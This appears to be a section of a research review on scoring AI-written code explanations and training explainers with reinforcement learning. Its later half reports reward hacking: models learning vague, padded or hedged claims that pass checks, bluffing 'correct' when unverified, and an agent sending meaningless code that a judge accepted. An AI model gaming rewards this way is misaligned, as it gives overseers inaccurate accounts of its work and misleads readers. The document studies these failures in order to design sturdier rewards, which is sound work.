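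Liu and colleagues turn the reader's needs into a checklist. For each of 205 documentation changes, models drafted specific requirements from the code and the reason for the change, about 16 on average, and project maintainers reviewed a sample. If $n$ requirements apply, the text meets $p$ of them and it contains $g$ prohibited items, such as invented commands, the score is

$$q = \min\left(c,\ 100 \cdot \frac{\max(0,\ p-g)}{n}\right)$$

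where $c$ is 60 if the text has a critical defect and 100 otherwise. Critical defects include false statements about important behaviour and the omission of anything the reader needs for the main task. A text that meets 19 of 20 requirements but fails a critical one scores 60 instead of 95.

An audit of 1,267 submissions found that 45.5% left out a step or decision the reader needed to finish the task, 36.6% misdescribed real behaviour, and 6.1% contained fabricated content. A submission could have several faults. Two of the audit's authors work for a company that builds documentation agents. Omissions were also the most common fault in *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (2025), where models explained how a passage of documentation relates to the code. On average, 69.3% of the faults were missing details or incomplete explanations, and 11.7% were misinterpretations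 or unsupported assumptions.

To apply this standard, somebody has to know the question. If a game always asks `top_scores` for three players out of thousands, E4 is all its developer needs. Another developer may reuse the function for a league of three players, and is unlikely to ask about `k` = 3 because the function's name makes the answer seem obvious.

### Reporting what the name wouldn't suggest

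An explainer could instead give priority to behaviour that a reader wouldn't expect. It could then leave out the order of the sort but would still have to say what happens with an empty list. A trainer can find unexpected behaviour by comparing the program with functions that models write from its name and parameters. The explanation then has to mention each kind of difference. *NaturalEdit* uses a similar idea for descriptions of code changes. Its raters scored the descriptions for accuracy, completeness and how prominently they presented important changes.

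This standard deals with E4 directly and keeps explanations short, but it has two weaknesses. First, expectations vary, so behaviour that an experienced Python programmer takes for granted may surprise a beginner. Second, some behaviour matters even when it is expected. Many programmers would expect a function called `save_report` to replace an existing file, but a user who loses last month's report would have wanted a warning. An explanation should therefore mention errors, security risks and data loss even when people who know the code would expect them.

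### Do raters notice what is missing?

People who rate code summaries penalise omissions, at least when instructed to. Crupi and colleagues found that Java summaries written by the functions' own developers averaged 2.97 out of 5 for content adequacy, compared with 4.68 for GPT-4-turbo's. Conciseness scores were almost the same, at 4.80 and 4.81. But the study defined adequacy as coverage of all the information in the code, so a developer's short note about purpose was bound to score badly.

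Raters agreed less about what was unnecessary than about what was missing. Krippendorff's alpha for conciseness was 0.58 for Java and 0.57 for Python, lower than for adequacy. Even agreement on adequacy seems to need clear guidelines, since Crupi and colleagues found an alpha of only about 0.2 in an older dataset with 226 raters. Definitions also differ between sets of ratings. *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation* (2025) describes one set that measures whether a summary lacks information needed to understand the code, and another that measures how much of the code's functional meaning it preserves.

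Omissions are much harder for models to detect than misstatements. The clearest evidence comes from medicine. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made flawed copies of accurate medical consultation notes by removing one fact, or by adding or altering one. They measured how often an LLM judge scored the flawed copy below the accurate note, counting ties as half, so that chance is 0.50. Across eight judge designs, the figure was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for removed ones.

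Asking the judges explicitly about missing information led them to reject more notes but did not make them much more accurate. With the simplest yes-or-no prompt, the judge rejected 40.3% of incomplete notes, up from 9.6%, but it also rejected 31.8% of accurate notes, up from 8.9%. Kiecker and colleagues' judge had the same tendency when they asked it about consistency.

It helped more to have a model first list the facts in the conversation, then check whether each one appeared in the note. This caught 24.6% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of accurate notes. A single prompt that asked for the same procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both methods still missed most omissions. The eight original judges had no reasoning budget, so their results may understate what a current model can do.

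Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the errors. The task was different, so this is only a hint that people don't share the models' weakness.

No one seems to have tested whether a judge notices that an explanation like E4 leaves out a case. The nearest experiment with code is in *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025). *AbsenceBench* gave models a code change from GitHub and a copy with about a tenth of the changed lines removed, and asked for the missing lines. This takes much less understanding than judging an explanation, since an ordinary file-comparison tool would find the missing lines without error. Even so, the best F1 score among the models, which date from 2025, was 0.40. When the researchers inserted lines instead, the three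 models they tested scored at least 0.86, though those lines came from *Harry Potter* and were hard to overlook.

### From a checklist to a score

Fox and colleagues' results suggest giving the judge a list of behaviours to look for, instead of asking whether anything is missing. But a model that writes the list can leave things out too. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models review answer keys with planted errors. The models detected wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. Letting a model reason first mostly fixed incomplete lists when a clear rule determined what belonged on them. For test suites, which have no such rule, reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 but not GPT-5.1.

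A list based on existing documentation will have the same gaps. *CodeWiki* (2025) derives its criteria for complete repository documentation from the projects' official documentation, so behaviour that the maintainers never described may not count as missing. Building the list from the program is safer. A parser can list branches, explicit errors and file operations, and comparison runs can add departures from the expected behaviour. For `top_scores`, the parser would list both outcomes of `k >= len(ys)` but miss the error for mixed lists, because that error arises inside `sorted`.

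Each behaviour $j$ then gets a weight $w_j$. Let $v_j$ be 1 if the explanation correctly settles that behaviour, 0 if it leaves the behaviour open without misleading the reader, and −1 if the reader would fill the gap wrongly. An explanation with no false claims scores

$$S(E) = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

and one with a false claim gets −1. Suppose the checklist for `top_scores` has five items: the order of the output (weight 1), the result for small `k` (1), the empty list for large `k` (3), the unchanged caller's list (1) and the error for mixed lists (2).

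| Explanation | Words | Share of items covered | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| E6, the line-by-line paraphrase | 31 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| E2 | 21 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| E4 | 15 | 0.4 | −0.13 |
| E5 | 14 | 0.2 | 0.13 |

E4 scores higher than E5 on simple coverage, but lower once misleading omissions are penalized. E6 still ranks first, though a 25-word limit would exclude it and leave E2 as the best. The limit has to suit the code, and a separate check for copying is still necessary.

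Setting the weights takes judgement, and raters need written rules to do it consistently. When two models graded the importance of medical facts without a rubric, their agreement was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.18). With a written rubric, kappa was 0.66, though this was for a different set of facts and a different pair of models. The maintainers who reviewed Liu and colleagues' checklists also disagreed about minor items, because some wanted comprehensive documentation and others wanted a simple path for the user.

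*Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026) treats omissions as worse than additions. Its raters score a summary's coverage and its extra information separately, and the F2 formula combines the two scores with more weight on coverage. On a scale from 0 to 1, half coverage with nothing extra would get 0.56, and full coverage with a score of 0.5 for extra information would get 0.83. This weighting is reasonable if the extra material is harmless, but some of it may be unsupported, so a reward for faithful explanations should penalise false additions separately.

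A checklist also does little to discourage padding. Liu et al. found that a judge flagged 3.2% of submissions when asked to look for wordy text with little information, and 7.6% when given specific patterns to look for, such as redundant paraphrases. He et al. warn that model judges tend to prefer longer answers, so counting words is safer than asking a judge whether a text is concise.

### Purpose first

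Developers often want to know what code is for before they want its boundary conditions, especially when searching hundreds of files for the right one. A short summary of purpose serves them better than E6, and its omissions are mostly abstraction. Agents often leave the purpose out. In Liu and colleagues' audit, 19.9% of submissions didn't make clear who the text was for, why the feature mattered or when to use it. One agent correctly documented how to select an older version of a protocol, but didn't say that this lets users upgrade one program without upgrading another that works with it.

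Descriptions at the level of intent can also reveal mistakes. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) examined which bugs in generated Python a reader could recognise from a plain-language description of the code's behaviour. A large share were recognisable, and 85.9% to 90.5% of those could be recognised from just the faulty line of the description and a few lines around it. The descriptions didn't expose bugs in the choice of library function, the meaning of arguments, the handling of return values or side effects. An explainer that writes only at this level will omit the same details, and some of those omissions will mislead readers.

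An explanation can meet both needs by starting with the purpose and then giving the exceptions: "Meant to pick the leaders for a scoreboard. Returns an empty list if k is at least the number of scores." A checker can test only the second sentence, so the first should earn nothing for accuracy without evidence from the programmer. Without the words "meant to", the first sentence would read as a claim that the function always picks the leaders, which is false for `k` = 3.

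## What does a model learn when trained against these checks?

An explainer rewarded for passing a check learns to write whatever passes it. Most error rates reported so far come from explanations not optimised against the check, so they understate how many false explanations will pass after training.

Suppose an untrained explainer writes 100 explanations. Fifty are true, 45 contain errors that the check always catches, and five contain errors that it always misses. The check misses five of the 50 false explanations, so its miss rate is 10%. Training makes the 45 rarer because they get no reward. If they disappear and the other two kinds stay in proportion, about 9% of the remaining explanations are false, and the check's miss rate rises to 100% even though the check hasn't changed.

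Training helped in this example, since the false share fell from 50% to 9%. But the reward can't lower it further, because the remaining false explanations score as well as the true ones. If the check also rejects one true explanation in five, true explanations score 0.8 on average while false explanations it can't detect score 1, so training moves the explainer toward those errors and can undo the gain.

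Picking the highest-scoring of several outputs has a similar effect without any training. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which studies this kind of selection, describes a long answer with many steps of mathematics that was wrong but ranked in the 99.8th percentile of a reward model's scores. An answer like this is more likely to turn up when there are more answers to choose from.

### Does exploitation grow during training?

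*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured such growth, but in answers to medical and science questions, not explanations of code. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria such as facts the answer should mention. A language model decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Three stronger models then reviewed the decisions, and the paper counted credit for a criterion as wrong only if all three rejected it.

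With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, 39% of new credits on medical criteria were mistaken at the start of training and 65% at the end. For science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Some of the rise under the weak judge may have occurred because real improvement slowed, which makes mistakes a larger share of new credits. But the answers also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, where the model trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its gain between steps 200 and 450.

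Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found no such growth when training models to write code. Two copies of a small model practised on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP. One copy earned its reward by passing the benchmark's own tests, about three per task, and the other by passing about a hundred extra tests per task. The weak tests paid out 8.37 percentage points more reward, but on new tasks the two copies ended only 0.20 points apart. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not rise over 400 steps. (About half of those programs were really wrong. The others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests.)

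Zhang found that the untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. When a right and a wrong program in the same group both pass, they get the same reward, so training favours neither, as in the first half of the example above.

The two results differ partly because of how much reward the models could gain by exploiting the checks. A program that is wrong in exactly the way three tests miss gets no more reward than a correct one, and it is hard to write on purpose. Making a sentence vaguer or an answer longer is easy, and it can raise the reward more than getting the facts right. Training an explainer is therefore probably closer to Mahmoud and colleagues' case. Zhang's models also had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones might find more to exploit.

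### Vague and untestable claims

Consider a reward equal to the share of an explanation's claims that the tests don't refute:

| Explanation | Claims | Not refuted | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| E1 plus "Returns a list. Takes two arguments." | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| E2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| E3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

E3, "Returns top scores and handles edge cases", scores the same as E2 because it contains nothing to refute. An explainer that might get the boundary wrong does better with E3 than with an attempt at E2.

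Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when a reward favours the safe option. In the part of their study that used code, models judged whether short Python functions were correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input that exposed the bug, which a checker could confirm. Or it could answer "correct", which the reward paid for without checking. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns its payment $b$. An attempted counterexample earns $r$ if it works, which happens with probability $p$. The attempt pays more on average when

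$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

They tested this threshold in seven conditions that also included logic problems and school mathematics. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in near-total bluffing, but most runs with a ratio well below 1 did. Some runs just below 1 recovered because practice raised $p$.

On code, honesty collapsed at a ratio of 0.95 and survived at 2. At 1.25 it first fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended. Honesty fell because learning to answer "correct" for correct programs also made the models more likely to give that answer for buggy ones. At a ratio of 3, learning to report bugs spilled over to correct programs instead, and both models called about half of them buggy.

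"Handles edge cases" is the same kind of safe option for an explainer. Suppose it scores 0.5, a correct statement of the boundary scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the explainer gets the boundary right 40% of the time. Trying to state the boundary then scores 0.4 on average, less than the vague phrase. Cutting the score for vague phrases to 0.2 makes trying worth twice as much as being vague. If the spillover on code carries over to explanations, raising that ratio far above 2 could lead an explainer to report odd boundaries in functions that have none.

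According to *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models trained to answer general questions with factual accuracy learned to avoid errors by writing overly brief or uninformative answers. Rewarding more informative answers countered this but significantly reduced accuracy.

For code, a trainer can use the mutant-exclusion score, which is zero for E3. But every extra detail in an explanation may rule out another mutant, so this score pushes the explainer toward a line-by-line paraphrase such as E6.

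The trainer can also lower the reward for each claim that no test can settle. This penalises vague claims such as "handles edge cases", but it also penalises a true statement of purpose or a claim that the function always finishes. Exempting one sentence about purpose would help, although the explainer could then move its vague claims into that sentence.

### Padding

The padded E1 earns 0.60 although it still contains both original errors. With 17 trivial claims it would earn 0.90. In a group of only E1 and its padded copy, the copy would get the positive advantage, and training would teach the explainer to pad.

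*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports this in the reinforcement learning experiment closest to explaining code. The programs were access policies, which allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a computer can work out exactly which features determine each decision. A model with four billion parameters explained individual decisions by citing features, and the exact reward was an F1 score for citing the right ones.

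Training on the exact reward raised that score from 0.731 to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. Arunkumar and colleagues then trained the model on a flawed reward that only measured whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing more features never lowers this reward, and in one explanation late in training the model cited eight features when three were enough. The flawed reward reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. A reward for recall alone had a similar effect, reaching 0.974 while the true score ended at 0.692.

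In ten further runs with other models and software, training on the flawed reward again produced a lower true score than training on the exact reward. The gap was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and five planned attempts to explain why it was smaller failed. Citing features for one decision is also a much simpler task than describing a whole program in prose.

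In question answering, padding takes the form of true but irrelevant facts. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rewarded a model for the share of its claims that were correct. That share rose by 24.7 percentage points, but the model's answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's. Adding a reward for detail led to more general statements, and the win rate fell to 36.9%. Replacing the detail reward with one for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

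A relevance term prevents padding only if it is strong enough. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that, for every method that gave long answers, about two-fifths of those answers contained correct but irrelevant claims. One method's reward rose with the number of such claims even though it included a relevance term. A length penalty, like the one in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), limits padding but encourages the model to leave things out.

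Checklists encourage padding too, even when the judge applies them well. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to including something and 8.6% to avoiding errors or unwanted material. A panel using the medical rubrics preferred answers from the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. A checklist of behaviours that a code explanation should cover could have the same effect.

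Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, added a term to a rubric reward, requiring each part of an answer to be necessary and correct. This raised the trained model's win rate against the model before training from 10.6% to 68.0% on one set of medical questions and from 22.1% to 74.1% on HealthBench. The answers covered the rubrics about as well as before and were shorter.

For code, a trainer could weight each claim by the number of mutants that only that claim rules out. "Returns a list" would then get no weight, and "leaves the caller's list unchanged" would get none unless a mutant sorts in place. This remedy can therefore remove the reward for stating a fact that some readers need.

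### Hedging

A hedge can protect a false claim from refutation. One hedged version of E1 reads, "Typically returns the k highest scores, highest first, and may return all of them if there are fewer than k." No single run can refute the first half, because of the word "typically". One run is enough to confirm the second half, and `top_scores([], 1)` is such a run because it returns an empty list, which technically contains all of the scores in the input.

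A checker could count "typically" as unresolved unless the explanation gives the condition. But if a program's output depends on chance or a network, the hedge may be the most accurate description available. Even for `top_scores`, "in some cases" in E5 is a useful warning.

Another approach is to have the explainer attach a probability $q$ to each claim and to score that probability:

$$S(q) = \begin{cases} 1-(1-q)^2 & \text{if the claim is true} \\ 1-q^2 & \text{if it is false} \end{cases}$$

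This is a proper scoring rule, which means the explainer gets the highest expected score by stating its honest probability. If the explainer is right 60% of the time, it scores 0.76 on average by stating 0.6 and 0.60 by stating 1.

The rule doesn't discourage padding, since an obviously true claim like "Returns a list" gets a full score when stated with a probability of 1. The rule also requires knowing whether a claim is true, but tests often show only that the claim hasn't been refuted. If half of all claims are false and the tests miss 30% of the false ones, 65% of claims pass. The explainer then scores highest by stating 0.65, the probability that a claim passes the tests, rather than 0.5, the probability that it is true.

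A third option is to let the explainer answer "unknown". If a correct claim earns 1, "unknown" earns 0 and a false claim loses $\lambda$, then a claim with probability $p$ of being correct has a positive expected reward only when $\lambda < p/(1-p)$. Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on school mathematics with a model that was right about 70% of the time, so the limit was about 2.3. One run with a slightly larger penalty kept answering, while two runs with a much larger one ended up declining almost every question. By the same rule, the two-point penalty for wrong predictions that would bring E1's score below E3's makes declining to answer the better choice for any explainer that is right less than two-thirds of the time.

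### Scoring something other than the text

Only one of these experiments trained a model to describe code in prose, and it used no reinforcement learning. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) added a second objective to ordinary training on text. A simple classifier predicted facts about the code, such as its running time, from the model's internal activity while it processed an explanation. Training adjusted the model so that these predictions matched the output of an automatic checker.

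The model reached 98.6% on this measure of consistency, but its prose was still wrong. For a selection sort, whose running time grows with the square of the list's length, the model filled in a set of separate tags correctly but wrote in its prose, "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass." In the examples that Ananthula and Kumarappan reviewed, the prose gave the right running time in about 18% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing among three options. Making the second objective 10,000 times as important made no difference.

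Much of this failure came from the training data, which deliberately paired code with explanations of other code. The models were also tiny by current standards, with at most 124 million parameters. So we can't use the 18% to judge how well a normally trained model explains code. But the experiment does show that a model can score almost perfectly on an internal measure while writing false text, if it isn't rewarded for writing true text.

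If a trainer asks for an explanation and a list of checkable claims but scores only the list, the model may learn to write an accurate list without learning to write an accurate explanation. The scored claims have to come from the explanation that people will read.

Even a reward based on the text can favour text that is useless to people. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) trained an agent partly against a model judge. The agent learned to send messages full of meaningless code, which the judge accepted until the researchers added a check on style.

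### Testing a reward before training

Arunkumar and colleagues found that they could predict much of the damage without training a model. They wrote explanations of known quality, including faithful, partial and padded ones, and compared them in pairs. The "selection error" is the share of pairs in which the reward gives the worse explanation the higher score, with ties counting as half.

The reward that the model exploited by padding had a selection error of 0.208. A reward that checked only whether the explanation named the right decision had an error of 0.504, no better than chance. A model judge had an error of 0.090, and training against it did no measurable harm in the only run. For the same amount of misranking, rewards that overrated explanations did more than twice as much damage in the original experiment as rewards that underrated them.

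The same calculation works for the share-of-claims reward on E1, the padded E1, E2, E3 and E4, with the mutant-exclusion score standing in for their true quality. Seven pairs differ in quality, and the reward ties on three of them, so the selection error is 1.5/7, or 0.21. The pair of E1 and its padded copy doesn't count, because both have a true score of zero. A trainer should therefore also check whether padding, hedging or vagueness raises the reward of an explanation that is equally bad without it.

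In a version of this audit, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong programs (rank correlation 0.80). Someone training an explainer could sample ordinary explanations in the same way and check them by hand.

### A composite reward

No single counter deals with every hack, so a practical reward has to combine several. Here is one possibility:

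$$R(E) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the tests refute any claim} \\ X(E) - 0.2\,U(E) - 0.8\,M(E) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$X$ is the share of mutants that the explanation rules out, and $U$ is the share of its claims that no test can settle. $M$ is the share of test inputs for which a reader confidently expects the wrong output. The weights are a matter of judgement, but with these values every unrefuted explanation scores at least as high as any refuted one.

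| Explanation | X | U | M | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1, padded or not | – | – | – | −1 |
| E2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E3 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.52 |
| E4 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| E5 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

The cheapest checks should come first:

1. Reject any explanation that is too long or copies the code.
2. Split the prose into claims and translate each one into a test. Have a second model restate the test without seeing the claim, and compare the two.
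3. Run the tests on the program with inputs drawn after the explainer has finished, and stop if any claim fails.
4. Run the same tests on the mutants.
5. Ask a reader who can't see the code to predict the outputs.

A trainer could replace the reader with a model that rebuilds the program from its description. That model would have to stay frozen, so that it and the model writing the descriptions can't develop wording that only they understand.

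The strict rule in the third step favours short explanations. If 5% of an explainer's claims are false and the errors are independent, an explanation with five claims passes 77% of the time and one with 20 claims only 36% of the time. The rule can also stall training, because when every explanation in a group fails, all of them get −1 and none has an advantage. Arunkumar and colleagues saw this kind of stall with the reward that checked only the decision. In 137 of 150 steps, it gave every explanation in the group the same score.

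A trainer could start with a small penalty for each false claim and switch to the strict rule once most explanations pass. Bottman and Oblomkov had some success with a similar schedule on logic problems. They first trained a model with a large reward for honest attempts and then reduced it. The model stayed mostly honest at the lower reward, although the same model bluffed when trained at that reward from the start. While the penalty is small, however, the false E1 could score higher than the true E4, because E1 rules out two of the three mutants and E4 only one.

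At least one good check should stay out of the reward, so that the trainer can notice when its results and the reward diverge. This check could be a person reading a sample of explanations, or exhaustive testing on programs with few possible inputs. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In every run, this likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

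Most of the computing goes into model calls. For example, a group might have eight explanations with five claims each, checked with 20 test inputs and 12 mutants. The program and its mutants produce 260 outputs, which the trainer can store and reuse for the whole group. Testing all 40 claims against those outputs takes 10,400 evaluations, but each is very fast. Translating, restating and comparing take at least 24 model calls, and the reader needs another 160 if it predicts one output at a time. If only three of the eight explanations pass the first tests, the reader needs only 60.

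## What if the program or its explainer is built to mislead?

`top_scores` is easy to explain wrongly, and a developer can build as many programs like it as training requires. Their names, comments and general shape suggest one explanation, but running them supports another. They are therefore useful for training a reward model, which has to learn to rely on the results of running the program. A misleading explainer is a harder problem, because its own text also suggests the wrong answer.

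### Building a program that looks like something else

This version of `top_scores` returns the same outputs as the original for every valid `k`:

```python
# Returns every score if k is too large.
def top_scores(xs, k):
    ys = sorted(xs, reverse=True)
    return ys[:k] * (k < len(ys))
```

The function combines four ways of misleading a reader. Its name implies that it always returns scores, but sometimes it returns an empty list. Its comment is stale, so it may have been true of an earlier version but is false now. The code follows a familiar pattern, sort and slice, but adds a step. That step uses a confusing idiom, because Python treats "true" as 1 and "false" as 0 in arithmetic, and multiplying a list by 0 gives an empty list. A hurried reader might think that the line multiplies each score.

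Researchers have built test programs with each of these features. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, gave functions names that imply the wrong behaviour, such as `compute_max` for one that adds numbers. Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeCrash*, inserted comments that contradict the code. Khatib and colleagues changed single steps of standard algorithms. One of their hash tables multiplied the number of items by the capacity instead of dividing, as is usual, and GPT-4 still described a division.

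Code that misleads by accident is common. Researchers have studied "atoms of confusion", small patterns that programmers misread in experiments and that each have a clearer equivalent. For example, a leading zero in C++ marks a number in base eight, so `013` means 11. *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor, 2026) cites an earlier survey of 14 large C and C++ projects that found one atom every 23 lines on average.

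To make a training pair, a developer can proceed as follows:

1. Change a program's names, comments or idioms without changing its behaviour, or change one step so that the behaviour differs.
2. Run the old and new versions on the same inputs to confirm which of these happened.
3. Write a true explanation $E^+$ and a plausible false one $E^-$ for the new version.
4. Find an input that refutes $E^-$, and test $E^+$ as thoroughly as possible.

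The reward model gives each explanation a score $r$ for program $P$, and training adjusts the model to reduce

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(P, E^+) - r(P, E^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the true explanation scores much higher. For the program above, E2 would be $E^+$ and E1 would be $E^-$, with `k` = 3 as the refuting input. A person doesn't have to judge which explanation sounds better.

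The developer also has to check that the intended change took place. Van de Wetering and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rewrite code so that one variable served several purposes. It returned the code unchanged every time, so all the tests still passed. The models they tested were generally better at removing confusing patterns like this one than at adding them. So it may be easier to start from confusing code and have a model write the clear version.

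### How far names and comments mislead models

Language models did very poorly in an early test on code with misleading function names. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) took 1,000 Python functions from public projects and put a line before each that swapped two built-in functions, such as `len` and `print`. After that line, a program has to call `print` to get a length. The models chose between the original body, which the swap had made wrong, and a corrected one. Every text-completion model preferred the wrong body every time. GPT-4 chose correctly in under 4% of cases, and two early Claude models did so in 10% to 18%. In some model families, larger models preferred the wrong body more strongly.

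Later experiments found smaller effects. The table gives the share of outputs predicted correctly with the original names and with misleading ones. The first three rows come from *When Names Disappear*, which used complex Python classes. The rest come from *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026), which compared small open models with 50 computer science students on short functions.

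| Who predicted | Original names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90.0% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o | 76.6% | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 34.2% |
| All students | 40.5% | 38.0% |
| Most experienced students | 40.5% | 55.6% |

The first three rows cover only 37 classes, so a drop of nine points is about three classes. The rise among experienced students is from 17 right answers out of 42 to 15 out of 27. That is too few answers to show that misleading names help experienced students, though there is no sign that the names hurt them.

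The meaning of names seems to affect the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model more than the loss of familiar ones. It scored 64.2% with short, meaningless names, as well as it did with the originals. In *When Names Disappear*, however, strings of near-identical characters often did more harm than misleading words, and DeepSeek V3 fell to 69.3% with such strings. A drop after renaming can therefore mean that the model mixed up the variables, and an experimenter needs a version with neutral names to tell whether it did that or relied on a misleading name.

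Names in a program can also trigger memorised answers. *When Names Disappear* gave models new inputs for contest programs and counted how often they returned the output for the old input. Llama 4 Maverick did so nine times with the original names and three times with misleading ones. It is therefore sensible to use new inputs in any check based on prediction.

False comments did more damage than most of these renamings. Lam and colleagues tested 17 models on 1,279 questions about short programs. Misleading comments lowered accuracy in predicting outputs by an average of 13.5 percentage points, misleading printed messages by 13.3, and plausible but false hints about the result by 11.1.

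With step-by-step reasoning, misleading comments reduced accuracy by 15% in relative terms instead of 24%, and misleading hints reduced it by 6% instead of 20%. But OpenAI's o3-mini, set to high reasoning effort, still fell from 100% to 71.6% accuracy on one set of contest programs when hints were added. It lost less at low effort, and DeepSeek-R1 lost less than one percentage point on the same programs.

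Telling the model to ignore comments was a weak remedy for false ones. DeepSeek-V3 answered 67.8% of the contest questions correctly without comments and 39.7% with false ones, and the instruction raised the second score only to 41.8%. When the model reasoned step by step, the instruction raised its score with false comments from 70.2% to 82.1%, still below the 92.1% it scored without comments. If a model is meant to ignore comments, the checker should delete them first, which a parser can do without changing what most programs do.

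The models in *CodeCrash* date from 2024 and early 2025, and there is less evidence on newer ones. GPT-5.2 did much better than GPT-4 in Khatib and colleagues' experiment, which suggests considerable progress. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 overrode wrong names in every test on readable code, although these were a few single runs by one researcher.

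Van de Wetering and colleagues tested GPT-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on atoms of confusion in C++. The models' explanations were correct for nearly every kind of atom, with the lowest accuracy, 90%, for numbers in base eight. The atoms reduced the accuracy of output predictions more. GPT-5.3 predicted all five outputs correctly when those numbers were written in ordinary form, but only two of five when they were in base eight. Five samples per atom is very few, but the contrast is plausible because an explanation can get the purpose and control flow right without working out the value that a prediction depends on. A reward for such explanations should require them to state that value.

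A low score for an explanation can be misleading too. *When Names Disappear* replaced informative names in code with uninformative ones, and the score for GPT-4o's summaries of whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. Many of the new summaries gave the code's operations but not its purpose, describing a Minesweeper game, for example, as a series of updates to a grid. The judge, also GPT-4o, compared each summary with a reference that named the purpose, so a summary could lose points even if everything it said was true. The drop therefore reflects missing purpose at least as much as lost accuracy.

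### Learning the marks of the construction

A reward model trained on constructed programs may learn how people construct them. In the dataset of swapped functions, the wrong body is always the one the original programmer wrote. A model could get a perfect score by always choosing the stranger-looking body, without checking which functions the first line swapped.

*How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) found that atoms of confusion also consistently raise a model's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. If every confusing program in the training set comes with an unexpected result, the reward model can learn to favour unexpected explanations whenever the code looks odd.

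The remedy is to vary the cues independently of the truth. Take the original `top_scores`, which returns an empty list for large `k`, and the ordinary version, which returns all the scores. Give each version an accurate comment in one copy and a false one in another. The reward model then chooses between E1 and E2. The table shows how three shortcuts would do:

| Result for large k | Comment | True explanation | Agree with the comment | Contradict the comment | Choose the unusual result |
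|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Accurate | E2 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Empty list | False | E2 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| All scores | Accurate | E1 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| All scores | False | E1 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

Each shortcut is right half the time, as guessing would be. A developer who trained only on unusual programs with false comments would use just the second row, where two of the shortcuts always work. The resulting reward model would distrust accurate comments and reject true explanations of ordinary functions. (The rewrites that Amster and colleagues used as controls, which change a text but keep its meaning, serve the same purpose.)

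Even a balanced set contains only the mistakes its builders thought of, and real mistakes may be harder to spot. As a judge, GPT-4o missed a far larger share of the errors in the contest submissions that Moon and colleagues collected than of the planted bugs in Jin and Chen's experiment.

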